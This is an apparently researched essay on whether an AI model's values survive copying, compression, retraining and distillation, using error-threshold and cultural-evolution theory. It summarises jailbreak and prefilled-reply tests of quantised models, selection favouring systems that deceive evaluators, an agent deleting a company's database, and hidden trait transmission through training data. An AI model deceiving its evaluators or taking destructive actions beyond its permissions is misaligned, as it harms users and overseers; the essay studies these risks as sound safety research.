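In one of the researchers' simulations, with 100 individuals, 16 possible variants and an error rate of about 0.016 per cent per symbol, the variants took turns at dominating. With about 1,600 individuals and an error rate of 0.3 per cent, the population stayed close to the mix that Eigen's theory predicts. However, the researchers reduced the best variant's advantage along with the error rate, so selection was very weak in the first simulation, where that variant copied itself only about 0.16 per cent faster than its rivals. They acknowledge that with a large advantage, the wait for another variant to take over might be extremely long.

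Finally, the best sequence has to stay the best. *Error Thresholds on Dynamic Fitness-Landscapes*, by Nilsson and Snoad, models a population in which the best sequence changes over time. It finds a second limit, above which copying is too accurate for the population to adapt, because near-identical copies include few variants that might suit the new conditions.

### Survival of the flattest

Selection can favour a worse design that tolerates errors over a better one that does not, as Bull and colleagues' model shows. Suppose type A has three offspring and type B has two, but mutation spoils twice the share of A's offspring. If B loses 10 per cent and A 20 per cent, A leaves 2.4 sound copies of itself and B leaves 1.8, so selection favours A. If B loses 30 per cent and A 60 per cent, A leaves 1.2 and B leaves 1.4, so selection favours B. The two are equal when B loses 25 per cent and A 50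 per cent.

Biologists call this the *survival of the flattest*, because they picture A on a tall, narrow peak of fitness and B on a low, broad one. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives a formula for the long-run growth rate of a population on a peak of height *f*:

growth = *f* × (2 / (2 + *ν* + √(*ν*² + 4*ν*)))^(*d*/2)

Here *d* is the number of separate ways in which a design can vary, and *ν* is the square of the ratio of the typical mutation size to the width of the peak. With two ways to vary, a peak of height 2 that is as wide as a typical mutation gives a growth rate of 0.76, while a peak half as high but ten times as wide gives 0.90. With ten ways to vary, the growth rates fall to 0.016 and 0.61, so a narrow peak reduces growth much more in complicated designs.

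Wilke reviews computer experiments with programs 54 to 272 instructions long. At high mutation rates, the flatter strain consistently beat the fitter one, even in populations of 250, which could try only a tiny fraction of the possible programs. In 2005, Wilke knew of no clear case in a living system, but Harris cites later virus experiments that support the prediction.

A rule for AI systems could be fragile in the same way. "Ask before deleting any file that a user created outside this session" is a good instruction, but a small change can ruin it. "Be careful with files" is less useful, but it means roughly the same thing after almost any rewording. If systems repeatedly rewrite their instructions and people remove only the obvious failures, the vaguer rule may last longer.

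### Mutation load and Muller's ratchet

Even when selection preserves the best design, copying errors keep a population's average fitness below that of its best member. The *mutation load* is this shortfall as a fraction of the best member's fitness. If each copy picks up an average of *μ* new harmful mutations, the load is in many cases about 1 − e^(−*μ*), which is the chance that a copy has at least one. At *μ* = 0.01 the load is 1 per cent, at 0.1 it is 9.5 per cent, and at 1, roughly the rate that Wilke gives for many RNA viruses, it is 63 per cent.

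The threshold is the point where this cost uses up the whole advantage. A sequence that copies itself twice as fast as its rivals can bear a load of up to 50 per cent. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (Iacovacci, 2026) expresses a similar balance by splitting each generation's change in average fitness into a gain from selection, which is never negative, and the average effect of new mutations, which is usually a loss.

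In small populations, chance adds to the damage. The sequence of 68 symbols in the table ends up with 1 per cent of the population. In a population of a million it has about 10,000 copies and is fairly safe. In a population of 100 it has about one, which leaves an average of one perfect copy. Under random sampling, there is a 37 per cent chance that it leaves none. Without back mutation, the best sequence is then lost permanently, the next best takes its place, and the same thing can happen again. Biologists call this process *Muller's ratchet*, after the geneticist Hermann Muller. Unlike Tomasello's ratchet, it loses something at each step. It also requires a finite population, whereas Eigen's threshold exists even in an infinite one.

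Developers of AI systems can counter the ratchet in a way molecules can't, by keeping the original prompt or weight file and restoring it whenever they like. This amounts to back mutation on demand. But someone has to notice the loss and know which version was good.

### Are people worse copyists than viruses?

Stevenson (2023), in *Modeling the structure and evolution of cultural information as Quasispecies*, applies Eigen's theory to human culture. He estimates the human error rate at between one in 100 and one in 10,000 per task, and the copying error rate of RNA viruses at between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Because people make more errors in communication than RNA viruses make in copying themselves, he argues, conversation and social media should produce a cloud of variants similar to that of the viruses.

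These rates have different units. The viral rate is per symbol of the genome, but a "task" in Stevenson's data can be typing one character, reading a five-letter word or dialling ten digits. The list includes a 90 per cent rate of failing to act within a minute in an emergency, which isn't a copying error. He takes his human rates from other people's compilations.

It is fairer to compare the number of errors in a whole message. Stevenson's example is a BBC headline of 26 words and 123 characters. At his rate of 1 per cent per character, someone retyping it would make about 1.2 errors. At his rate of 0.03 per cent for misreading a clear five-letter word, someone reading it would make about 0.008. His figures for viruses, with genomes of 1,000 to 10,000 symbols, give between 0.01 and 1 error per copy. Retyping the headline is therefore about as error-prone as replication in the least accurate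 viruses, and reading it is slightly more accurate than replication in the most accurate ones. The claim is true of typing when errors are counted per symbol, but not of communication in general.

Many human errors also leave the meaning unchanged. One of Stevenson's examples begins "The cat sat on the matt", and his variants of the sentence repeat the misspelling without confusing anyone. People also use what they know to correct errors, as when a student fixes a lecturer's slip while taking notes.

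Stevenson extends the theory to vocabulary and reasons that an error rate of one in a million would allow a language of 100,000 to a million words, roughly the size of English. But that rate comes from a judgement about acceptable error in engineering tasks. A vocabulary also differs from a single sequence that a learner must get entirely right, because a person who misunderstands one word still knows the others. His simulations include no selection, so they show how errors produce variety but not where selection would fail to control it.

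### Applying the formula to values

Applying Eigen's formula to AI systems requires deciding what counts as a symbol, what counts as an error and who does the selecting. The answers differ for a list of principles in a prompt, a behavioural profile (a record of how a model tends to act across many situations) and a weight file.

| Carrier | Length, *L* | Accuracy, *q* | Advantage, *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
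| List of principles | Number of principles | Chance that one principle keeps its meaning through one rewrite | How much more often people or agents reuse a complete list than a damaged one |
| Behavioural profile | Number of separate tendencies | Chance that a new model stays within a set distance of the old one on one tendency | How much more often developers build on models with the right profile |
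| Weight file | Number of bits | Chance that one bit stays the same | How reliably a check rejects a damaged file |

A list of 20 principles, each with a 99 per cent chance of surviving a rewrite, has an 82 per cent chance of surviving whole. Selection can keep it if complete lists leave at least 1.23 times as many copies as damaged ones. If the chance per principle is 95 per cent, the whole list survives 36 per cent of the time, and complete lists must leave 2.8 times as many copies. This calculation assumes that principles are lost independently, but a summary may drop a whole paragraph of them at once. It also treats a list with 19 of the 20 principles as no better than an empty one. A nearly complete list may work so well that nobody prefers the full one, and selection then doesn't protect the missing principle.

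The threshold is easier to meet if copies must preserve only the principles and not their exact wording, because many wordings have the same meaning. Similarly, many RNA sequences fold into the same shape, so *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* calculates one threshold for keeping an exact sequence and another for keeping the shape.

Selection also has to be strong enough to preserve a single rule. Suppose agents pass on notes that contain a rule about deleting files, and each handover has a 1 per cent chance of permanently losing the rule. If notes with the rule leave twice as many copies as notes without it, about 2 per cent of the notes will lack it in the long run. If they leave 10 per cent more copies, about 11 per cent will lack it. If they leave only 1 per cent more, the rule will slowly disappear.

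A behavioural profile is harder to fit into the formula. Tendencies such as honesty and caution overlap, and they vary by degrees, so a new model never matches an old one exactly. Dividing the same models' behaviour into 1,000 tendencies instead of 10 changes both *L* and *q*. The formula can't give a meaningful limit until researchers have fixed how to measure both and have evidence that the errors are independent.

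The 140-gigabyte weight file in the earlier example contains about 1.1 trillion bits. Stevenson gives digital error rates of between one in a billion and one in ten trillion per bit. At the higher rate a copy would contain about 1,100 wrong bits, and at the lower rate nine copies in ten would be perfect. With an advantage of 2, Eigen's formula would limit the file to about 700 million bits at the higher rate, far fewer than it has. But the formula greatly overstates the danger, because one wrong bit among a trillion usually has little effect on behaviour. Software can also compare a short fingerprint of the copy with that of the original and copy the file again if they differ. This is an extreme form of selection, in which damaged copies leave almost no descendants.

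The formula has a further limitation for AI because it assumes random errors, whereas a model that summarises a principle or designs its successor changes things in particular directions. Harris therefore replaces random mutation with a branching tree of possible programs, in which each program designs its own descendants and never returns to an earlier design. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that humans give its descendants. Harris shows that average fitness need not rise under these rules and can fall towards zero. However, it reaches the highest attainable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy that keeps reproducing the same design. In his model, then, some reliable copying is enough for selection to preserve a good design, even if most descendants differ greatly from their parents.

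### Chains without selection

If damaged copies do as well as good ones, *s* is 1 and ln(*s*) is 0. Selection then can't maintain a sequence of any length, however accurate the copying is, so there is no accuracy threshold to stay above.

The clearest case is a single chain, in which each system passes its values to one successor and nobody compares the results. As in Enquist and colleagues' one-parent case, a rule with any constant chance of loss eventually disappears. If that chance is 1 per cent per copy, the probability that the rule survives falls to a half after 69 copies and to below 1 per cent after 500. If it is one in a million, the probability falls to a half after about 690,000 copies. These numbers match those in Eigen's example, because an advantage of 2 makes up for losing half the copies, but in a chain they are the number of copies before a loss becomes likely.

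The chance of loss can fall from one copy to the next. If it is 1 per cent at the first copy and halves with each later copy, the rule has a 98 per cent chance of lasting for ever. This could happen if a text changed less each time as its wording approached an attractor.

People can also add selection to a chain. Suppose a summary keeps a rule 90 per cent of the time. If an agent writes three summaries and a checker with access to the original picks one that has the rule, the chance of losing it falls from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent. This assumes that the summaries fail independently, but summaries by the same model may well all leave out the same thing.

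The choice also has to favour the value. If a developer always keeps the shortest summary, notes that include the rule may leave fewer copies than notes that don't. Then *s* is below 1, and the rule dies out even if *q* is exactly 1. Harris finds a similar problem when people decide which AI systems to reproduce. If deceiving the evaluators improves a system's chances of being reproduced, selection favours deception as well as real ability. He suggests basing the decision on purely objective measures, such as performance on a well-defined computing task.

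## Is an exact copy of a model's weights an exact copy of its values?

An exact copy of a model's weights gives every continuation of a text the same probability as the original does, if both run on the same software and the same kind of machine. The two may still act differently, because behavior also depends on the text they receive, the tools they can use and chance, none of which is in the weight file. Copying the weights therefore preserves whatever they contribute to a value. How much that is depends on what people count as the value and how finely they measure it.

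### Why a file copy is exact

A computer stores each bit as one of two well-separated physical states, such as a high or a low charge. To copy a bit, it reads the charge, determines which state is nearer and writes that state. Small disturbances therefore disappear at each copy, whereas a photocopy of a photocopy keeps every smudge. An error gets through only if a disturbance pushes a bit past the halfway point. Disks and networks also add spare bits that let them repair most of the remaining errors.

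After copying a file, software compares fingerprints of the original and the copy, which programmers call *checksums*. With the widely used SHA-256 method, changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated checksum, and a damaged copy would match by chance about once in 10⁷⁷ tries. At Stevenson's highest error rate, one wrong bit in a billion, the 140-gigabyte file would practically never arrive intact, so software checks large files in pieces and fetches only the damaged pieces again. At that rate, a piece of 100 million bits arrives intact nine times in ten, so the receiver needs about 1.1 attempts per piece on average.

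A checksum shows only that the copy matches the file it came from, so the copy will contain any mistake already in that file. Memory errors can also corrupt a weight after the model is loaded. Most wrong bits change one weight slightly, but in BFloat16, a common 16-bit number format, a single wrong bit can turn a weight of 0.01 into a number with 37 digits.

Living cells correct their copying too. The enzyme that copies DNA removes most wrong bases as it goes, and repair proteins then check the new strand against the old one. Most RNA viruses don't correct their copying this way. The table compares typical biological error rates with Stevenson's rates for digital copying.

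| What gets copied | Length | Errors per symbol | Average errors per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA virus | 10,000 bases | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 to 1 |
| *E. coli* bacterium | 4.6 million bases | about 2 in 10 billion | about 0.001 |
| Human DNA, parents to child | 6 billion bases | about 1 in 100 million | about 60 |
| 140-gigabyte weight file, no checks | 1.1 trillion bits | 1 in a billion to 1 in 10 trillion | 0.1 to 1,100 |
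| The same file, with checksums and recopying | 1.1 trillion bits | practically none | practically 0 |

The human figure covers a whole generation, during which the DNA is copied many times. An unchecked weight file can contain more errors than a bacterium's DNA because it is longer. Cells repair mismatches one at a time and have no checksum for the whole genome, so some errors become permanent.

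### The same file on different runs

At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software picks a token. Most products pick at random according to those probabilities, a method called *sampling*.

The model in the earlier example asked before deleting files in 97 of 100 test cases. It could be a model that always asks in 97 of the cases and never in the other three, in which case two exact copies would fail in the same three cases. Or, because its outputs are sampled, it could have a 3 per cent chance of not asking in each case. Two copies with identical weights would then disagree on about 6 per cent of the cases. To tell which explanation is right, the developer has to run each case many times.

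Always picking the most probable token removes this chance, but the output can still vary. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In arithmetic that keeps four digits, 1,000 plus 0.4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 1,001. The chips that run language models do many additions in parallel, in an order that can vary. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that the resulting tiny differences usually leave the chosen token unchanged. But if two tokens are almost tied, a difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the text may then diverge.

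According to *DiFR* (2025), the order depends on the chip, the software version and how busy the server is. Fixing the random seed and handling one request at a time do not guarantee identical output (*Beyond Reproducibility*, 2026). *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) finds that with BFloat16 arithmetic, even a model's accuracy varies significantly between run settings. Ferrara (2026) points out in *QuantiBias* that two identical files can also run at different precision, because the serving software may calculate in 16 bits or in 4.

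These differences come from the set-up used to run the weights file, and keeping that set-up fixed can remove them. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) regenerated 100 replies from each of two small models on the same set-up, and every reply matched the first version token for token.

### The same file in different situations

Changing the input can affect behaviour much more. Kaya also gave Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about three billion weights, 562 harmful requests. The model almost never complied when it wrote the whole reply itself, but when Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, it went on to write harmful content 18 per cent of the time.

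A model's behaviour also depends on the type of question. Qwen3.6-27B, the model Ferrara studied most closely, refused 98 per cent of directly harmful requests and chose the unbiased answer to about 97 per cent of multiple-choice questions, yet it volunteered a stereotype in about a quarter of its open-ended answers. Letting the model reason before answering roughly halved that bias in Qwen but made no difference in Google's Gemma.

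Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, measured how much the details of a situation change models' moral choices. They gave 22 models 302 dilemmas, each with two possible actions, one of which broke a rule such as "Do not kill". They then rewrote the dilemmas in up to three ways: by spelling out the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, by describing the victims' suffering vividly, or by replacing strangers with family. They asked about each version 60 times, varying the wording of the question and the order of the answers.

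In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually kept to the rule. Most rewritings made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break it. A survey of 132 people found shifts of similar size, but the people responded most to family ties, while most models responded most to the stated consequences. Some of these shifts may be good judgement, since few people think consequences should never matter. The results for the models cover only stated choices, so their actions could shift by more or less.

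The same tendencies can lead to different outcomes depending on a model's tools and memory. The Cursor agent could erase PocketOS's database only because it had access to the firm's hosting provider. A copy with the same weights but no such access could make the same misjudgement without deleting anything. Summer Yue's agent presumably had the same weights on her small test inbox as on her large one, but by her account, compaction removed her instruction while the agent was working on the large one.

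### Compressed copies

Many people run a model from a smaller file than the one its developer tested. *Quantisation* shrinks the file by rounding each weight to one of a few allowed values. A 4-bit file allows sixteen values, and each small group of weights, often 64, has its own scale that sets them. If the weights in a group lie between −0.08 and 0.07, the allowed values could be the multiples of 0.01 in that range, and a weight of 0.0137 would become 0.01. With the scales included, this takes about 4.5 bits per weight, so the 140-gigabyte file shrinks to about 39 gigabytes. *Pruning* instead removes some weights or sets them to zero.

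Either way, the error arises once, when someone makes the smaller file, and every copy of that file inherits it, like one large mutation followed by near-perfect copying.

Kaya compared 8-bit and 4-bit copies of three small models with their 16-bit originals, generating every reply by taking the most probable token at each step. In one test, the models continued a compliant reply that Kaya had started. In another, they wrote full replies to 400 *jailbreak* prompts, which are designed to get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. A separate model judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked.

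| Comparison with the original | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit copy, started replies: identical text | 8% | 35% | 7% |
| 8-bit copy, started replies: same verdict from the judge | 90.4% | 89.9% | 97.0% |
| 8-bit copy, started replies: change in rate of complying | +0.7 points | −1.2 points | −1.2 points |
| 4-bit copy, started replies: same verdict from the judge | 82.0% | 81.5% | 92.0% |
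| 4-bit copy, started replies: change in rate of complying | +6.2 points | 0.0 points | −1.6 points |
| 4-bit copy, jailbreak prompts: change in rate of complying | −2.3 points | −10.3 points | +3.8 points |

Most replies from the 8-bit copies were worded differently and some verdicts changed, but the changes went both ways and nearly cancelled out. Of the shifts in the table, only the 6.2-point rise and the 10.3-point fall are statistically significant. Kaya's own labels for a sample of replies put the rise at 19 points, with a margin from 6 to 33. The judge's figure is probably lower because it missed replies that hit the length limit soon after the model began to comply. The fall in Llama is not clearly an improvement, because that copy also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak.

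Kaya then tested whether any errors of the same size would have shifted compliance in the same way. He built copies of the two models whose compliance had shifted, with the rounding errors shuffled or replaced by random noise. These changes moved compliance by up to several points in either direction and averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of every rounding error shifted compliance in the opposite direction, although neither reversed shift was significant by itself. Halving or doubling the errors changed the shift almost in proportion. The effect therefore depended on the particular pattern of errors, which can't be seen from a count of wrong symbols, as in Eigen's formula. With errors half their real size, Llama already complied 5.8 points less often, although its result on a standard quality check barely changed.

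Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested six models of up to about seven billion weights in several compressed formats and found much larger losses in some copies. In nine of the compressed copies, text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine were made with AWQ and GPTQ, two methods that use sample text to choose the rounded values. The judged refusal rate changed by less than 3 points in copies that kept at least four bits per weight in GGUF, a family of formats popular on personal computers.

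The two studies got different results for Llama-3.2-3B. The refusal rate of Kadadekar's AWQ copy was 23 points lower than the original's, while Kaya's copy showed no significant change on jailbreak prompts. The studies used different prompts, and they made their copies with different software, so the copies have different rounding errors. The compression method is therefore a poor predictor of how a particular copy will behave, and Kaya advises testing each copy against its original.

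The evidence on honesty is more reassuring for 4-bit copies. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) finds that nearly all of them judged whether plain, negated and "A and B" statements were true about as well as 16-bit models did. One 2-bit copy of an eight-billion-weight Llama model did up to 40 per cent worse. "Deceptive" prompts also had a strong effect, often turning truthful answers into false ones.

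Compression made little difference to the bias that Ferrara measured. An independent judge found stereotypes in 24 per cent of open-ended answers from the 4-bit copy of Qwen3.6-27B and 27 per cent from the 1-bit copy. A weaker judge from the same model family found much less bias but a clearer rise, from 4 to 8 per cent, which Ferrara treats as provisional. On pruning, Ferrara cites Xu and colleagues (2024), who found that compression can make generated text less safe while accuracy on tasks holds up. None of these tests included questions about a compressed model's preferences, as Zhang and colleagues' questionnaires did, so the evidence on stated preferences is indirect.

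### What is fidelity measured on?

How faithful the 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B is depends on the measure. Its replies are identical to the original model's 8 per cent of the time and get the same verdict 90 per cent of the time, while its overall rate of complying is within a percentage point of the original's. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) makes a similar distinction for accuracy, by tracking whether a compressed model gets the same individual questions right instead of only the same number of them.

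Researchers who study human culture face the same difficulty. Charbonneau (2019), in *Understanding Cultural Fidelity*, imagines two archaeologists comparing a pot with its copy. One studies how pots carry liquids and may call the copy faithful, while the other studies decoration and may call it poor. Both can be right. He distinguishes the accuracy of one act of copying from a mechanism's general tendency to produce close copies. He rejects the idea, common in his field, that a mechanism has a single degree of accuracy whatever it transmits. For example, a stone-tool maker may do better to copy the purpose of each step and adapt the blows to the stone than to imitate every movement, even though imitation sounds more accurate.

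File copying comes unusually close to having a single degree of accuracy, because its bit error rate is the same whether the file contains a language model or a photograph. Quantisation is more like Charbonneau's cultural examples, because its effects vary with the model. The same 4-bit recipe made one model comply more and another comply less, and caused no significant change in a third.

Measured fidelity depends as much on the level of detail as on the choice of trait. Charbonneau and Bourrat (2021), in *Fidelity and the grain problem in cultural evolution*, call this level of detail the *grain* of a description. In their example, learners copy a trait with small errors. A learner matches the teacher 33 per cent of the time if an observer sorts the results into five classes, 68 per cent with three classes, and 95 per cent if the observer records only whether the trait is present. A claim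 about fidelity should therefore specify both the trait and the grain.

A copy that is accurate at a fine grain is also accurate at a coarser one, but a coarse match doesn't guarantee a fine one. A potter who copies a carnelian pot in scarlet has reproduced red but not the exact shade. Charbonneau and Bourrat also warn that some grain is always coarse enough to make two things match. A developer could misuse this by calling a compressed model's values intact because it is "still helpful", even though its refusal rate has fallen by 20 percentage points.

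Averages can hide a rare failure in the same way. Suppose a compressed copy matches its original except in one situation in 1,000, when someone asks it to delete backups. The two agree 99.9 per cent of the time, and a test of 500 random situations has a 61 per cent chance of missing the difference. An exact copy can also surprise its developer by making a mistake that the original would have made too, if the original's users never asked about backups and the copy's users often do.

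### Genes, weights and environments

Biologists mostly avoid the grain problem because they have a good reason to prefer one description. Bourrat and Charbonneau (2022), in *Grains of Description in Biological and Cultural Transmission*, point out that a DNA molecule could match the original perfectly in its sequence of bases but poorly in its carbon isotopes. Geneticists ignore the isotopes because only the bases are known to affect the organism. DNA also passes from parent to offspring without being rebuilt from the parent's body or behaviour. In culture, however, ideas and behaviour produce each other in turn, so no stage is clearly equivalent to the gene.

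Bourrat and Charbonneau mention computer code copied between hard drives as an exception to how culture is usually passed on, and copying a model's weights closely resembles that case. The weights produce the model's behaviour, but the behaviour doesn't change the weights unless someone trains the model further. Distillation and training on text are more like culture, because the next system learns from what the last one produced.

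Even so, two models can behave the same without having identical weights. Swapping two units in the same layer of a network, along with all their connections, changes the file but leaves the model's answers the same apart from rounding. Similarly, different DNA sequences can code for the same protein.

A DNA sequence also leads to a particular trait only in a particular environment, so Bourrat and Charbonneau assume "an identical developmental environment" when they link sequence to trait. A Himalayan rabbit, for instance, grows black fur only on the cooler parts of its body. If someone shaves a white patch and keeps the skin cold, the new fur grows in black. Context similarly affects how a model behaves, but the effect normally ends with the conversation unless something goes into a memory file.

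### Was only half of the value copied?

A model's values may depend on both its weights and its context, much as a rabbit's colour can depend on both its genes and the temperature, so someone who copies only the weights may copy only part of what produces those values. Suppose that two systems each ask before deleting files in 97 of 100 cases. One learned to ask in training, and the other asks because its system prompt tells it to. If their developers copy both weight files exactly to new servers with empty prompts, the first system will probably go on asking, but the second may well stop. The developers could not have seen this difference in how the systems behaved on the old servers, but they could have found it by running both without a system prompt.

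The objection is therefore right about the second system. Whether it is right about the first depends on how much of a tendency survives a change of context. Sauter and Schirmer plotted how often each of the 22 models broke the rules in the rewritten dilemmas against how often it did so in the originals. The slope was close to 1, so a given rewriting raised the rate by a similar amount whether a model had started out strict or lenient. The differences between models mostly survived, so they probably came from the models themselves, though the situation also affected how often they broke the rules. But these were small changes to written dilemmas, and a hostile system prompt or a long session with tools might change behavior much more.

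An exact copy of a model's weights also inherits its sensitivity to context. Sauter and Schirmer made a model more or less sensitive to context by adjusting its internal activity as it ran, which suggests that the model represents this sensitivity internally. Biologists call the range of traits that one set of genes produces across environments its *reaction norm*. An exact copy has the original's entire reaction norm, including its responses to prompts that nobody has tried yet. If a value is that whole pattern of responses, the copy has all of it. If a value is how the system behaves in one deployment, the copy has it only in similar contexts. Under either definition, it makes no sense to attribute half of a value to the weights, because behaviour depends on weights and context jointly, as a rectangle's area depends on its width and height.

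The definition of a value used here, a stable tendency across many situations, lies between the two, so any claim that a copy has the same values has to state the range of situations tested. Much of the context can also be copied exactly, including system prompts, tool settings and memory files, although the memory files will start to differ as soon as the two systems do different work. The developer can't copy the tasks that new users will bring, but can rerun the old tests with the new server's prompt and tools and add cases typical of those users.

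## Which values survive further training or distillation into a new model?

Developers often train a copied model further, so it is no longer an exact copy. They also train new models on an older model's answers. Either way, the original model's values have to survive training that adjusts billions of weights, usually for some other purpose, such as writing better code.

### When a model acquires its stances

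Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four models through *post-training*, the stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Preference optimisation comes next, using pairs of answers to the same question to make the answer marked as better more probable.

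At regular points the researchers asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and collected five answers to each. GPT-4o classified every answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 and agreed with GPT-4o 92 per cent of the time. The researchers defined a model's value on a topic as the average probability of each stance.

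Supervised fine-tuning quickly changed the models' stances, and the direction depended on the examples. The researchers used two public datasets, neither designed to teach values: WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers written by a model. On immigration, WildChat raised the share of neutral answers from a Llama model with three billion weights by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first 9 per cent of training. Alpaca raised the share of neutral answers by 1 point and of supportive ones by 15. These shifts match the data, in which 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat answers are neutral and 67 per cent of Alpaca's are supportive. Bhatia and colleagues suspect that WildChat's neutrality comes from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. If so, the new models inherited a stance from another company's model.

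The researchers then applied three methods of preference optimisation:

- PPO trains a separate model to score answers and rewards high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.
- DPO directly raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and measures both against the starting model.
- SimPO drops the comparison with the starting model and nearly stops pushing once the better answer leads by a set margin.

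Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training changes stances little on standard data, but their results include exceptions. On climate change, SimPO raised supportive answers by 27 points and PPO by 20, more than Alpaca had done on immigration. Most of the shifts were smaller, and the researchers explain this well. In the standard datasets, the better and worse answers usually take the same stance and differ in tone or length, so training on them does little to change the model's own.

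To test this, they wrote new pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When training favoured the supportive answers on immigration, DPO shifted the small Llama model by 53 points, SimPO by 15 and PPO not at all. When training favoured opposition, DPO moved the model only part of the way. Loosening PPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model allowed larger shifts. An early value can therefore survive later training because the later data never contradict it, or because the training method keeps the model close to its starting point.

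Zhang and colleagues, whose questionnaires suggested that models have a stable centre, seem to disagree about how much training can do. They describe a "rigidity" in finished models, which fall back on their own preferences despite instruction tuning. Part of their evidence is an emoji-prediction test in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept repeating the same wrong answers, which shows stable errors more than stable values. They also recommend updating the weights wherever prompts fail to shift a value, so they too expect training to work.

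### Retraining a finished model for a task

Many companies take a model that already has its values and train it for their own work. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured the side effects in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They trained four finished models, with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, on mathematics or programming. Before and after this training, they tested 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusing harmful requests, telling the truth, flattering the user, seeking power and accepting shutdown.

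The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions with a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes its own attempts and a program rewards the correct ones. Each method gave 60 results, one for each combination of four models and 15 aspects. They averaged each result over the two subjects and judged it against a margin of 5 points.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning with checkable answers |
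|---|---|---|
| Average size of the shift | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |
| Clearly shifted | 18 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Equivalent to the original | 32 of 60 | 47 of 60 |
| Unclear | 10 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

After supervised fine-tuning, changes in individual scores ranged from a fall of 26 points to a rise of 18. Rises and falls were about equally common, so a single average score for "alignment" would have hidden most of the change. Scores on safety, factual accuracy and the tests about power and shutdown changed most. Reinforcement learning probably changed scores less because the model was learning from answers it could already produce. All three clear changes after reinforcement learning were in the largest Llama model, which became better at resisting jailbreaks and endorsed fewer stereotypes, but also made up more facts.

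Flattery increased early and then partly receded, while one model's ability to follow exact instructions had dropped by 7 points at the first check and by 12 at the end. Even where behaviour recovered, the model's internal activity kept moving away from the original, so the model was producing the old behaviour in a different way. Stopping training early would not help much, because substantial drift had already appeared by the time the model learned the task.

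Elcock and colleagues could reduce the drift by adding a penalty to supervised fine-tuning:

total loss = error on the examples + β × Σ *P*(*z*) log(*P*(*z*) / *Q*(*z*))

Here *P*(*z*) is the retrained model's probability for the next token *z*, *Q*(*z*) is the original model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The sum, called the *KL divergence*, is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. In the two models the researchers tested this way, raising β from 0 to 0.5 cut the average shift from 4.7 to 2.3 points. The penalty also undid improvements, because it pulls the model back towards the original even where the original was worse.

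The study covers a single round of retraining. If each round moved a measure by about 5 points, up or down at random, its typical distance from the original would grow with the square root of the number of rounds and be about 16 points after ten. If every round moved it the same way, the distance would be about 50 points.

### What a sample of answers leaves out

In distillation, a student model learns from a limited sample of the teacher's answers rather than from its weights, and many different teachers could have produced the same sample. Such a sample easily misses rare cases. For example, 1,000 sessions will usually not reveal whether a teacher always asks before deleting files or fails to ask in one session in 10,000. Even 3,000 sessions without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below one in 1,000.

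More data solves this problem slowly, but the answers still contain little information about situations that nobody asked about. If all the sessions involve spreadsheets, a teacher that is careful with backups and one that is careless with them may produce the same transcripts. How the student handles backups then depends on its starting weights and on how its training happens to generalise.

Common habits are copied more accurately, but still with some error. If the teacher asks in 97 per cent of deletion cases and the sample contains 100 such cases, the rate in the sample will typically be off by about 1.7 percentage points. Developers who run the teacher can reduce this sampling error by training the student on the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next token. An action that the teacher takes once in 10,000 sessions still has a probability in that list, even if it never turns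 up in a sample.

### Model collapse

These losses can add up when each model learns from the one before. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained in a chain, each on its predecessor's text, lost the rarer parts of the original data and eventually produced poor text. They called this *model collapse*, and people often cite it when warning about filling the web with machine-written pages.

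Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that collapse happens only when developers discard the old data. If they add each generation's output to the original data, the error stays within a fixed limit.

A simple case shows why. Suppose each model estimates one number, such as how often to ask before deleting a file, and each new batch of examples introduces a random error with variance σ². If every model sees only its predecessor's output, each error adds to all the earlier ones, and the variance after *n* generations is *n*σ². If the batches pile up instead, the newest makes up only 1/*n* of the pool and adds only σ²/*n*². The total is then

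σ² × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …)

which never exceeds 1.65σ², however long the chain. After 100 generations the variance is 100σ² in one case and about 1.63σ² in the other.

For a value to survive, the original examples of it have to stay in the training data. Pooling data doesn't help preserve a rule that the first batch didn't contain.

### Traits in data that never mention them

All the errors so far are errors of loss, or of noise. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found an error of a different kind, in which a student acquires something that the developers had tried to keep out. Their paper in *Nature*, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, calls it *subliminal learning*. The basic experiment has five steps:

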